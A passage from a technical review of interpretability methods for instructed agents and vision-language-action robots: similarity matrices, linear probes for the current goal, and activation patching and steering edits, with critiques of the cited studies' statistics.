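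$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi_g)} = \frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top} M \phi_g}.$$

With their fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red diamond only 29%. The table is a similarity matrix derived entirely from behaviour. For an instructed agent, a researcher could build one such matrix from the agent's choices between objects and another from its goal vectors, then check whether the two agree.

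Whether an agent favours shape or colour depends on the particular shape and colour, so "shape beats colour" is still too simple a summary. In the fitted table, red and blue have larger values than the diamond shape. The agent trained on a red diamond accordingly preferred red things to diamonds, although the agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to built-in tendencies of convolutional networks. That can't be the whole reason, because Hill and colleagues' agent and Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers were also convolutional but favoured colour. The objects, backgrounds and training vocabulary probably matter more. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and the seed mattered a lot in the earlier mazes, so their averages over many agents are more trustworthy than a comparison of any two agents.

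### What carries over to agents given instructions

In the maze studies, colour and shape always predict reward together, so the agent can rely on either. An agent following instructions usually needs both. If it is told to "go to the red torch" in a room that also contains a blue torch and a red pillar, it will lose reward by using only colour or only shape. We therefore shouldn't expect an agent trained on well-mixed rooms to share the maze agents' biases for words it knows.

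When two properties always occur together in the training data, an agent can learn to associate a word with either one. The "dax" example shows that an agent can take this shortcut even when it receives instructions. Robot datasets may contain many accidental pairings of this kind. If every bowl in a dataset is white, the agent can learn that "bowl" means anything white, and its goal vector for "bowl" may end up near those for other white objects.

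Because agents can depend on particular colour channels, their similarity matrices may differ between training runs. An agent that finds yellow things by their red channel might represent "yellow" near "red", while the same agent trained with another seed might represent it near "green". Averaging the two matrices would hide both patterns. It is safer to test each run separately, and to include a hypothesis matrix based on shared channels alongside the one based on human colour vision.

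Training history may matter too. In Brown and Young's two-stage agents, preferences from the first goal persisted after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new one. VLAs also train in stages, starting from a vision-language model with its own tendencies. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) taught three such models made-up words through examples in the prompt. Overall, the models extended the words by shape more than by colour. This tendency was usually stronger with pictures than with text. In text, the models gave extra weight to whichever feature came first in the description, which favours colour in English phrases such as "red ball". The untrained GRU of the previous section gives more weight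 to the noun at the end.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with human volunteers. Both were less willing to keep using a new word for an object when its shape changed than when its texture changed, but the models extended words to many images that people rejected. A VLA may therefore start with a preference for shape, unlike an agent that learns from pixels alone. Neither study involved robot policies, so it is unknown whether the preference survives training on movements.

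### Do goals learned through action match those learned from text?

If perception and action shape goal vectors, an agent that learns words only by acting might arrange them differently from a language model that learns only from text. Milano and Nolfi tested this with their BabyAI agent, which learned by behavioural cloning, and concluded that language, vision and action converge on partly shared structures of meaning. Their overlap scores, described in an earlier section, are high for long lists of neighbours and low for short ones. The study's design and the composition of its instructions help to explain those scores.

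The agent works in a single room of 6 by 6 cells and receives colour images instead of BabyAI's usual integer codes. A small transformer computes the goal vector, which serves as the query for cross-attention over the image features. Further layers convert the result into one of six actions. The trained networks succeeded in up to 95% of tasks that required moving away from an object and 85% of the others, regardless of which synonymous phrase the instruction used.

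Milano and Nolfi then took vectors for the same 108 sentences from six pretrained models. For Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, they averaged the last layer's vectors over all the words. For BERT, they used the vector of a special token at the start of the sentence, and for CLIP and BLIP, which also learned from captioned images, they used the output of the text encoder. The comparison is between two sets of sentence vectors. The agent computes its vectors from the words alone, and action affects them only through training, although the paper describes them as action representations.

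The overlap score is called precision at $k$, or P@$k$. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of sentence $i$ in the agent and in the other model, then

$$P@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average. With $k = 15$ neighbours and $n = 108$ sentences, the average is 15/107, or 0.14, which is about what Milano and Nolfi's random vectors scored.

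The paper's abstract gives a P@15 of 0.70 to 0.73 for the best matches, but its results table has slightly lower figures, from 0.66 for BLIP to 0.70 for DeepSeek. Scores between the three language models range from 0.83 to 0.93. Chance contributes little to the high scores. The correction used in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts the chance level and rescales the rest, would lower 0.70 only to 0.65.

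In a second test, Milano and Nolfi rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's vectors as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch, on a scale where unrelated spaces score about 1. If one space had more dimensions, they first reduced it with PCA. The three language models scored about 0.75 to 0.80, so most of the mismatch remained even for the best of them. BLIP scored above 0.85 although its P@15 was nearly as high as theirs, so two spaces can evidently have similar neighbours without having a similar overall arrangement.

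### Shared meaning or shared words?

Each instruction combines an opening phrase, an object and a colour, so its neighbours are easy to predict from shared words. For example, five instructions differ from "go to the red ball" only in colour, two only in object and five only in the opening phrase. These 12 share two of that instruction's three parts, another 45 share one, and 50 share none.

Now suppose that two systems know nothing about meaning and rank neighbours only by the number of shared parts, breaking ties at random. Each list of 15 contains all 12 of the closest instructions and three of the next 45. The expected overlap is (12 + 3 × 3/45)/15, or 0.81. The same calculation for shorter lists gives:

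| $k$ | Chance | Shared words only | Agent and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Counting shared words would produce more agreement than Milano and Nolfi measured at every length, so shared meaning isn't needed to explain how high their scores are. The measured scores are probably lower because the agent and the language models each give some words more weight than others, and their weights differ.

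Other research makes it likely that language models rely on shared words here. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether a sentence lies closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. Models often failed this test at every depth. Even models trained to judge similarity struggled when only a colour, a size or a relation changed, and colour is one of the three things that vary in BabyAI's instructions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds across nine language models that two uses of one word with different meanings overlap more than two different words with the same meaning. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, likewise found that cosine similarity between sentence vectors captures shallow commonalities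 that don't predict how well the vectors work in particular tasks.

The measure is also coarse because it counts 15 neighbours, which is 14% of the whole set. Researchers measuring the agreement between image and text models had typically counted 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues found that even this captured only broad categories, and that the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched among 15 million items. Milano and Nolfi's setting corresponds to counting about 142 neighbours among 1,024.

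The best defence of Milano and Nolfi against the word-overlap explanation is that BERT and CLIP scored only about half as high as the three language models, although they received exactly the same sentences. If shared words explained everything, BERT and CLIP should have matched the agent too. BERT's low score is especially hard to explain by word overlap. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that BERT's similarity scores tracked the number of edits between two sentences about twice as strongly as human ratings of similarity did. Part of the gap could come from how the researchers extracted the vectors, because they averaged over all the words for the three language models, which carries every shared word into the result. But BLIP also supplies one vector per sentence from its text encoder, and it still scored 0.66. Something other than word overlap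 therefore separates these models, although it need not be meaning.

Gröger and colleagues give the reply some general support. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry between image and text models disappeared, but agreement in neighbours remained. Neighbours are therefore reasonable to measure, though the correction, like Milano and Nolfi's shuffling test, can't separate the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning.

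Only the synonyms in the data can separate the effect of shared words from the effect of shared content. All the other words in this small language have distinct meanings, so instructions that share words also share content. "Go to" and "move towards" describe the same behaviour, as do "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid". If synonymous instructions were closest together in both the agent's and a language model's representations, the 36 instructions with "go to" or "move towards" would all have matching nearest neighbours, because each has exactly one synonym. P@1 would then be at least 36/108, or 0.33, but the highest measured value was 0.07.

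At least one of the two systems therefore doesn't put synonyms first. It could be the language model, which may place "go to the red ball" closer to "go to the blue ball" than to "move towards the red ball". In that case the agent might have learned the meanings of the phrases better than the language model did, but P@$k$ would still be low because it measures only agreement between the two systems.

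The same vectors allow a more direct test, which is to compare each instruction with the five others that have the same object and colour but a different opening phrase, and check whether the nearest is a synonym. The synonyms share no more content words with the original than the alternatives do. By chance, the nearest would be a synonym one time in five for "go to" and "move towards", and two times in five for the three escape phrases. If the trained agents did much better than chance and untrained copies of them did not, the trained agents would have learned from their demonstrations that two different phrases call for the same behaviour.

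## Reading the current goal from the agent's memory

An agent told to "go to the red ball before go to the blue key" has the same goal vector at every step, although it should head for the ball first and then the key. Researchers therefore look for the current target in the agent's recurrent memory.

A researcher can use a probe to test specifically whether the agent's memory alone is enough to identify which object comes next. Comparing whole memory states in a similarity matrix doesn't help much here, because the memory also reflects walls, recent turns and whatever else the agent has just seen.

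### Training a linear probe

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes without changing it, and save the contents of its memory, $h_t$, at every step.
2. Label each step with the current target. In the example, the label is "red ball" until the agent reaches the ball and "blue key" after that.
3. Train the probe on some of the episodes. A linear probe gives each possible target a score, which is a weighted sum of the memory's numbers, and converts the scores into probabilities: $p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.
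4. Test the probe on episodes it did not train on.

The training and test sets have to be split by whole episodes. The agent's memory is nearly identical at consecutive steps, so a random split of steps would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

The probe is linear to limit how much it can compute on its own. A more powerful classifier could work out the current target from a memory that holds only the instruction and a list of visited objects.

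The labels normally come from a program that tracks the instruction and which objects the agent has visited, so an agent that wrongly heads for the key first still gets the label "red ball". A probe trained on these labels tests whether the memory encodes the target the agent should be pursuing. To read the target it is pursuing, a researcher could label each step with the object the agent reaches next. The two sets of labels differ only in episodes where the agent makes a mistake, so those episodes are the most informative.

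### What counts as a good score

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret when some labels are much more common than others. If 90% of steps have the label "red ball", a probe that always answers "red ball" is right 90% of the time. The recovery score corrects for this:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority rate}}{1 - \text{majority rate}},$$

where the majority rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The score is 0 for a probe that does no better than this and 1 for a perfect probe.

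For ordered instructions, even this correction is too lenient. Suppose there are 18 equally common targets (three object types in six colours), so the majority rate is 1/18. A probe that reads the instruction from the memory and always names the object to visit first will be right about half the time, if the agent spends equally long travelling to each object. Its recovery is 0.47, although it has no information about the agent's progress. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of a probe trained on the goal vector alone. With a baseline of 50%, the probe that always names the first object has a recovery of 0, and a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of 0.80.

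A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For an agent's current target, a researcher could give a random label to each combination of instruction and stage. A probe that learns these labels almost as well as the real ones would provide little evidence that the memory represents targets.

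*Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where this check changed which layer the experimenters used. They probed a model that processes written transcripts, then retrained the probe on random labels that depended only on the transcript's phrasing. The early layers' high scores turned out to come partly from memorised templates, so the experimenters used layer 18 from then on, although accuracy on the real task was highest at layer 4.

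Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the agent uses it. In many reinforcement learning agents, the same memory feeds an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is needed only for training. An agent that has reached the ball is closer to its reward, so a record of progress helps the critic estimate future reward even if the actor doesn't use it. The same caution applies to probes that read a VLA's prompt with over 99% accuracy.

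### Training an agent to be readable

Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, used a linear probe to read the current target of a BabyAI agent. A GRU encodes the instruction, two FiLM layers combine it with the agent's view, and an LSTM feeds an actor and a critic. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Its instructions joined two or three targets with "before" or "after", and visiting them out of order ended the episode without reward. One level added "twice" or "thrice", which required repeated visits to an object.

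The researchers compared an ordinary agent with an "Aware" agent, which trained together with its probe. The Aware agent's loss had an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} - \beta \sum_c y_c \log p_c.$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct current target and 0 for the others, $p_c$ is the probability the probe gives to target $c$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. This term trains the LSTM as well as the probe, so the memory changes to make the target easier to read.

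For a fair comparison, van der Meer and colleagues then froze both agents, recorded a fixed number of episodes from each, and trained a new linear probe on each set of recordings. The Aware agent's new probe was more accurate than the other agent's on all four levels, though they published the accuracies only as a bar chart, without exact values. The Aware agent's original probe was even more accurate, probably because it had trained on far more steps.

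The probe on the ordinary agent measures what learning from reward put into the memory, while the one on the Aware agent mostly measures whether the extra training worked. The probe would be just as accurate if the extra term had only added a readable copy of the target that the actor never uses. A high score for the Aware agent therefore doesn't show how an ordinary agent keeps track of its goals.

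The extra training might still produce a better agent. Both agents succeeded in essentially every episode on the two simplest levels and 98% of the time with three targets. With repeated visits, the Aware agent succeeded in 81% of episodes and the ordinary one in 71%. The researchers also tested both on rooms where one object had an unfamiliar colour, an unfamiliar type or both. Because only one object changed, an agent could in principle identify it by elimination. The success rates (ordinary agent → Aware agent) were:

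| Level | New colour | New type | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, "before" | 76% → 77% | 22% → 35% | 31% → 41% |
| Two targets, "before" or "after" | 67% → 68% | 12% → 25% | 14% → 40% |
| Two targets with repeated visits | 45% → 59% | 17% → 10% | 28% → 11% |
| Three targets | 48% → 54% | 7% → 24% | 13% → 33% |

The Aware agent did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but several differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. It clearly did better on new types with three targets, and clearly did worse on repeated visits when both type and colour were new. On the two harder levels, it often avoided the familiar object, as it should have, but then failed to reach the unfamiliar one before time ran out. It seems to have learned which object to leave for later, but not to treat an unknown object as the target.

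In a further experiment, Van der Meer and colleagues applied the extra term at most three times per episode instead of at every step. The memory became harder to read than the Aware agent's, though still easier than the ordinary agent's. Yet success with new object types rose from 35% to 42% on the simplest level and from 25% to 33% on the level with "before" or "after". If the Aware agent generalised better because its memory was more readable, we would expect these rates to fall.

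### When reward alone teaches an agent to keep track

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied more generally when an agent that learns only from reward keeps track of the stage it has reached. The tasks involve no language and allow an exact answer. Each is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a rule for how each symbol moves it from one state to another. At every step the agent picks the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state.

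In the parity task, the agent earns the reward if the final number of 1s is even. An agent that keeps count can guarantee success whenever it controls the last symbol and otherwise has a 50% chance, so the best possible success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. An agent can't beat random play without information about the count.

The agents were GRU networks with 128 memory units. Allchin trained a linear probe on each agent's own episodes, split 70/30 by episode, to read the true state from the agent's memory. With A2C, a weak reinforcement learning method, the parity agents reached 0.66 of the optimum, and the probe beat the majority rate by only 1 percentage point. With PPO, they reached 0.79, and the probe beat the majority rate by 13 points, compared with about 46 for a GRU trained directly to predict the state. The network could therefore hold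 the count, but it often didn't learn to do so when trained on reward.

Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, using five random seeds for each. An automaton counted as a failure if the average recovery was below 0.5. Failure depended strongly on whether any symbol merges states, meaning it sends two different states to the same one. No symbol does this in parity, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Of the 103 automata without merging, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 with merging.

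This may be because random symbols hide the effect of early actions on the reward. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent doesn't yet react to later symbols, an action with $s$ steps left affects the reward only when the agent controls all of them. With a control probability of 0.5, the chance of this is $0.5^s$, or about one in a thousand for ten steps. Allchin presents this as a candidate mechanism, since an agent that does react to later symbols can avoid this problem.

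"Go to A before go to B" is a more favourable task. Once the agent has reached A, that stays true, and reaching A again changes nothing. The symbol "reached A" therefore merges two states, "not yet at A" and "already at A". PPO solved one of Allchin's hand-designed tasks with a similar structure, in which a single event sets a value the agent has to remember. A BabyAI agent trained by reward may well track its stage for the same reason, although merging doesn't guarantee success.

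Good performance was usually a sign that the agent had learned the state. Agents reached 85% of the best possible reward on 28 automata, including 26 of the 47 with a readable state and only 2 of the 106 without one. A readable state was a weaker sign of good performance. On a task that required sequences to end in 1000, the probe beat the majority rate by 62 points, but the agents earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

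Allchin also tested whether agents use the state that the probe reads. Allchin changed the memory along the probe's direction for another state, checked whether the agent's preferred action became the one that state calls for, and compared the results with same-sized changes in random directions. In seven agents trained with an additional loss for predicting the state, the action changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. In five agents trained by reward alone on another task, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions. Two of these five were no more sensitive to the probe's direction than to a random one, although the probe could read the state from their memory.

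This suggests that an extra loss like van der Meer and colleagues' can give an agent a state that it uses. But the reward-only agents performed poorly on their task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Board layout in agents that learn by imitation

An agent's next move depends on where things are as well as on its current target. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, probed BabyAI agents for the layout of the board. The agents were six-layer transformers trained to imitate BabyAI's hand-written bot by predicting its next action in a million episodes. One agent received the instruction, its past actions and the board at every step. A "blindfolded" agent received the same inputs, except that it saw only the first board. In half of the training episodes it also saw the last board, because it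 otherwise had too little information to learn what the instructions meant.

The probe took the activity at an action and predicted the resulting board. It was a two-layer network, so it could do more computation than a linear probe. The results for a single room with eight objects are below. Location is scored by accuracy and the rest by mean average precision, which gives rare object types and colours as much weight as common ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

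| What the probe predicts | Copying the first board | Untrained blindfolded agent | Agent with all boards | Blindfolded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 10.2 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Object types, whole board | 82.2 | 24.4 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| Colours, whole board | 80.1 | 19.7 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Object types near the agent | 39.8 | 47.8 | 84.4 | 75.2 |
| Colours near the agent | 23.2 | 31.8 | 83.4 | 75.1 |

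The whole-board scores are weaker evidence than they look, because almost nothing but the agent moves in these episodes, and copying the first board does better than either probe. The location scores are more impressive, because the blindfolded agent never sees its new position and has to infer it from its actions. Still, a trained agent might store its starting position and its moves separately, and the probe could be what combines them. Testing a linear probe would help rule this out.

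Probes recovered the whole board more accurately from the blindfolded agent's memory, but did better on nearby cells with the agent that could see the board. Yun and colleagues suggest that an agent with the current board in its input doesn't need to store a copy and can use its memory for what matters to the next move. If so, when a probe fails to find information in an agent's memory, the agent may still be able to get it from its input when needed.

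When the researchers trained a blindfolded agent without instructions, the score for colours on the whole board fell from 67.4 to 21.4, close to the untrained score of 19.7. The score for location fell only from 99.5 to 88.1. Colour has no effect on how objects behave in this room, so it matters only because instructions mention it. Following instructions therefore seems to be why the agent encoded colour.

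These probes decode the agent's surroundings, not its target, and two agents could represent the same board while heading for different objects. Yun and colleagues also trained agents on a four-room level with instructions such as opening a door and then moving a key. The probes again recovered location from the blindfolded agent (99.0), but they scored 74.7 on nearby object types, compared with 98.5 for the agent that saw every board. A probe for the current subgoal would be most useful on this level.

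### Goal distance and plans in a language model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied probes to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model, without training it on the task. The model was given a maze as text, with sides of 7 to 15 cells, and had to choose one move at a time towards a goal square. The researchers recorded the model's activity just before and just after its written reasoning. The goal's location varied but the task was always to reach it, so the study concerns where a goal is rather than which goal an instruction names.

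One set of probes used the activity and a cell's coordinates to predict what the cell contained. On 11-by-11 mazes, a two-layer probe was right for 75.7% of cells and a linear one for 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the maze nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could explain the gap. Its score for "goal" is a weighted sum of the activity plus a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the activity raises or lowers that score equally in every cell. The probe therefore has almost no way to move the goal from maze to maze, even if the model encodes its location linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

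The two-layer probe's top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true location, even in the largest mazes. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the written reasoning.

Other probes predicted the length of the shortest path to the goal. The linear probe's average error was 3.4 steps before reasoning and 3.1 after, and the two-layer probe's was 3.2 before and 2.7 after. The probes explained 36% to 47% of the variance in distance. Maze size may account for part of this, since larger mazes tend to have longer paths.

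The researchers trained a small transformer to read plans by predicting up to ten of the model's upcoming moves at once. The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. If all four moves are equally common, these are recovery scores of 0.22 and 0.55. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves all correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but a probe that detected only that the goal was somewhere down and to the right, and picked between those two moves at random each time, could reach 3% in an open maze. Some of the apparent plan may therefore be only a general direction.

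The result after reasoning also shows how much a probe can miss. By then the model gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, so information about the next move must be available to the model. The probe still gets a third of the moves wrong.

Arghal and colleagues followed up with activation patching, which replaces activity in one run with activity from another. They used pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and so called for different actions. Patching a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked, but patching all layers together did. The all-layer result is less surprising when the patch covers the text of the maze, because replacing every layer there is much like showing the model the other maze. The single-layer failures are compatible with a model that uses the goal's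 location but holds it in many layers at once, so that the unpatched layers still supply the original location.

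## Editing a goal inside the agent

Maps and probes don't show whether the agent uses the activity they describe. To find out, a researcher has to change that activity while keeping the instruction and the scene the same. If the agent then heads for a different object, the activity must affect which object it chooses.

### Activation patching and steering

To write activation patching as a formula, let $h_\ell^A$ be the activity at layer $\ell$ when the agent receives instruction A, and $h_\ell^B$ the activity in the same scene under instruction B. The researcher runs the agent under A, makes the replacement

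$$h_\ell^A \leftarrow h_\ell^B,$$

and lets the later layers compute as usual. If $m$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability of heading for B's object, the effect of the patch is

$$E_\ell = \frac{m(A \text{ with } h_\ell^B) - m(A)}{m(B) - m(A)}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and an effect of 1 means the agent behaved as if it had received instruction B. Patching one layer or one word at a time locates the relevant activity. Wulff and Cangelosi use attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, and Grant and colleagues extend patching to whole episodes.

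Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activity instead of replacing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction might be the difference between the average activity for two goals, or the weights of a probe. Steering can change one property of a goal at a time, but a large $\alpha$ may produce activity unlike any that occurred in training.

Either kind of edit can change behaviour simply by damaging the network, so it needs controls:

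- **A random direction of equal size.** This shows what a push of that size does regardless of its content. It is a lenient control, because in a layer of 2,048 numbers a random vector has only about 2% of its length along any given direction, and may miss everything that later layers respond to.
- **An unrelated goal's vector.** If the vector for "green door" also sends the agent from the red ball to the blue one, the original edit may only have erased "red ball".
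- **General competence.** The edited agent should still move around normally and reach its new target about as often as an agent that received the matching instruction.

### From red ball to blue ball

Suppose a BabyAI agent is in a room with a red ball, a blue ball, a red key and a blue key, and its instruction is "go to the red ball". A researcher replaces its goal vector with the one for "go to the blue ball".

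In an agent like the one Chaplot and colleagues built, the words reach the policy only through the goal vector. Replacing the vector is the same as changing the instruction, so a successful edit shows little more than that the researcher made it correctly. The test is more informative in a VLA, where the instruction is spread over many vectors and layers. If the robot still heads for the red ball after some of them are replaced, either the instruction reaches the action by another path or the robot isn't using it.

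Changing only the colour tests how the goal vector is organised. The researcher can estimate the change from red to blue using keys and boxes, so that the edit contains no information about blue balls:

$$v' = v_{\text{red ball}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_{\text{blue key}} - v_{\text{red key}}) + (v_{\text{blue box}} - v_{\text{red box}})\right].$$

In the earlier toy example, taking the colour change from the pillars and adding it to red torch gives (1, −1, 2, −2) + (−2, 2, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 2, −2), which is exactly blue torch. A trained encoder would probably only come close, and the agent's behaviour shows whether that is close enough:

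| The edited agent goes to | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The blue ball | The colour change works for balls as it does for keys and boxes, and the policy uses it |
| The red ball | The policy relies on some other part of the vector for the colour of balls, or the edit is too small |
| The blue key | The edit disturbed the object type, or colour now outweighs it |
| The red key, or nothing | The edit probably damaged the goal vector |

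An agent that had lost its goal and picked an object at random would still reach the blue ball a quarter of the time. If the room held only the two balls, it would reach the blue one half the time, so including the keys makes the test stricter.

### A maze agent with a movable target

Researchers have redirected an agent this way in a simpler setting without language. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Di Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

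About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. They then replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from other mazes and examined the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate.

Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This is a good control because the walls differ in both conditions. If the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's location, the 11% would be zero, so they must carry other information too. In a separate test on 30 mazes, patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% with the cheese at a random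 location and 0.88% with it in the same place. Patching 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by setting one of its 32,768 activations at this layer to 5.5. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Placing cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The network was hardest to steer toward squares far from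 the route to the top-right corner.

The researchers also built a steering vector by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to pursue the cheese in a test of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in a different maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. It therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular place rather than the value the network assigns to cheese.

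An instructed agent has to represent both which object is its target and where that object is. The maze edits change only the represented location, because the maze network always had the same target.

### Edits that change speed and height

Some of the best-controlled edits to VLAs change how a robot moves, not what it is trying to reach. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

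$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its list of output weights, called a value vector. The value vector has the same format as the model's final output, so the model's output layer can convert it into a score for every word. If the top words are "fast", "faster" and "quick", the neuron may represent speed. The researchers selected groups of such neurons and clamped them by setting $f_i(x)$ to a fixed value $\alpha$ for every input.

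In simulation, they used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, and ran each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks ten times per setting. They clamped groups of 10 or 20 neurons at strengths between 2 and 20. On average, the gripper moved 28% farther with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. This compares two edits with each other rather than with the unedited model, so the "slow" neurons might have reduced movement while the "fast" ones had no effect. In a similar test with "up" neurons, clamping those in the later half of the network produced an average displacement of 0.086, compared with 0.007 for those in the first half.

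The researchers also tested a real robot arm with $\pi_0$-FAST, a version of $\pi_0$ that outputs movements as tokens. They fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at different heights and 120 of carrying a toy seal at different speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. They then clamped six neurons at a strength of 10 and recorded ten runs per condition. Clamping the "low" neurons lowered the penguin's path and clamping the "slow" neurons made the predicted movements smaller, but clamping the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results close to the unedited robot's. Clamping six random neurons made little difference, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the edit.

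In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unedited model's movements while the researchers recorded what each edited model would have done at every step. The test therefore doesn't show how an edited robot would behave over a whole episode. In both tests, the robot had practised the slow and low movements, so the edits selected among familiar ways of doing the same task.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a linear probe to decide how large each edit should be. Their probe, which they call an observer, averages a layer's activity over all tokens to get $x$, and predicts a property of the movement as $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$. If the prediction falls below a chosen minimum $\xi_{\min}$, a controller adds

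$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to every token. This raises the prediction by $W^\top u = \xi_{\min} - \hat\xi$, exactly the amount needed. It is also the smallest edit that works, because any part of $u$ at right angles to $W$ would add length without changing the prediction. A prediction above a chosen maximum gets the corresponding edit downwards, and one within the range gets none. The formula guarantees only what the observer predicts, so the robot's behaviour still needs testing.

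The main tests used $\pi_{0.5}$, which also learned by imitation. The robot had to lift an object either less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm, with 100 simulated runs for each limit. The controller made the robot much more likely to meet the limit, and the robot still usually completed its task. Directly clipping the robot's commanded movements also worked well, so controlling height doesn't require editing the activity.

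The controller also changed how the robot grasped objects, which is harder to do by clipping. It raised the share of grasps at the base of a wine bottle from 28% to 73% in 100 simulated runs, and at the handle of a coffee mug from 14% to 74% in 50 runs on a real robot. Changing the prompt raised these shares to only 40% and 46%, and clamping neurons by Häon and colleagues' method gave 3% and 38%. But the target object stayed the same in each test.

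### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

An observer needs examples labelled with the property of interest. A sparse autoencoder can find directions without labels. In its standard form, which *Llama Scope* (2024) describes for a language model, training works as follows:

1. Record a layer's activity $x$ on many inputs.
2. An encoder converts it into features, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
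3. A decoder uses the features to reconstruct the activity, $\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

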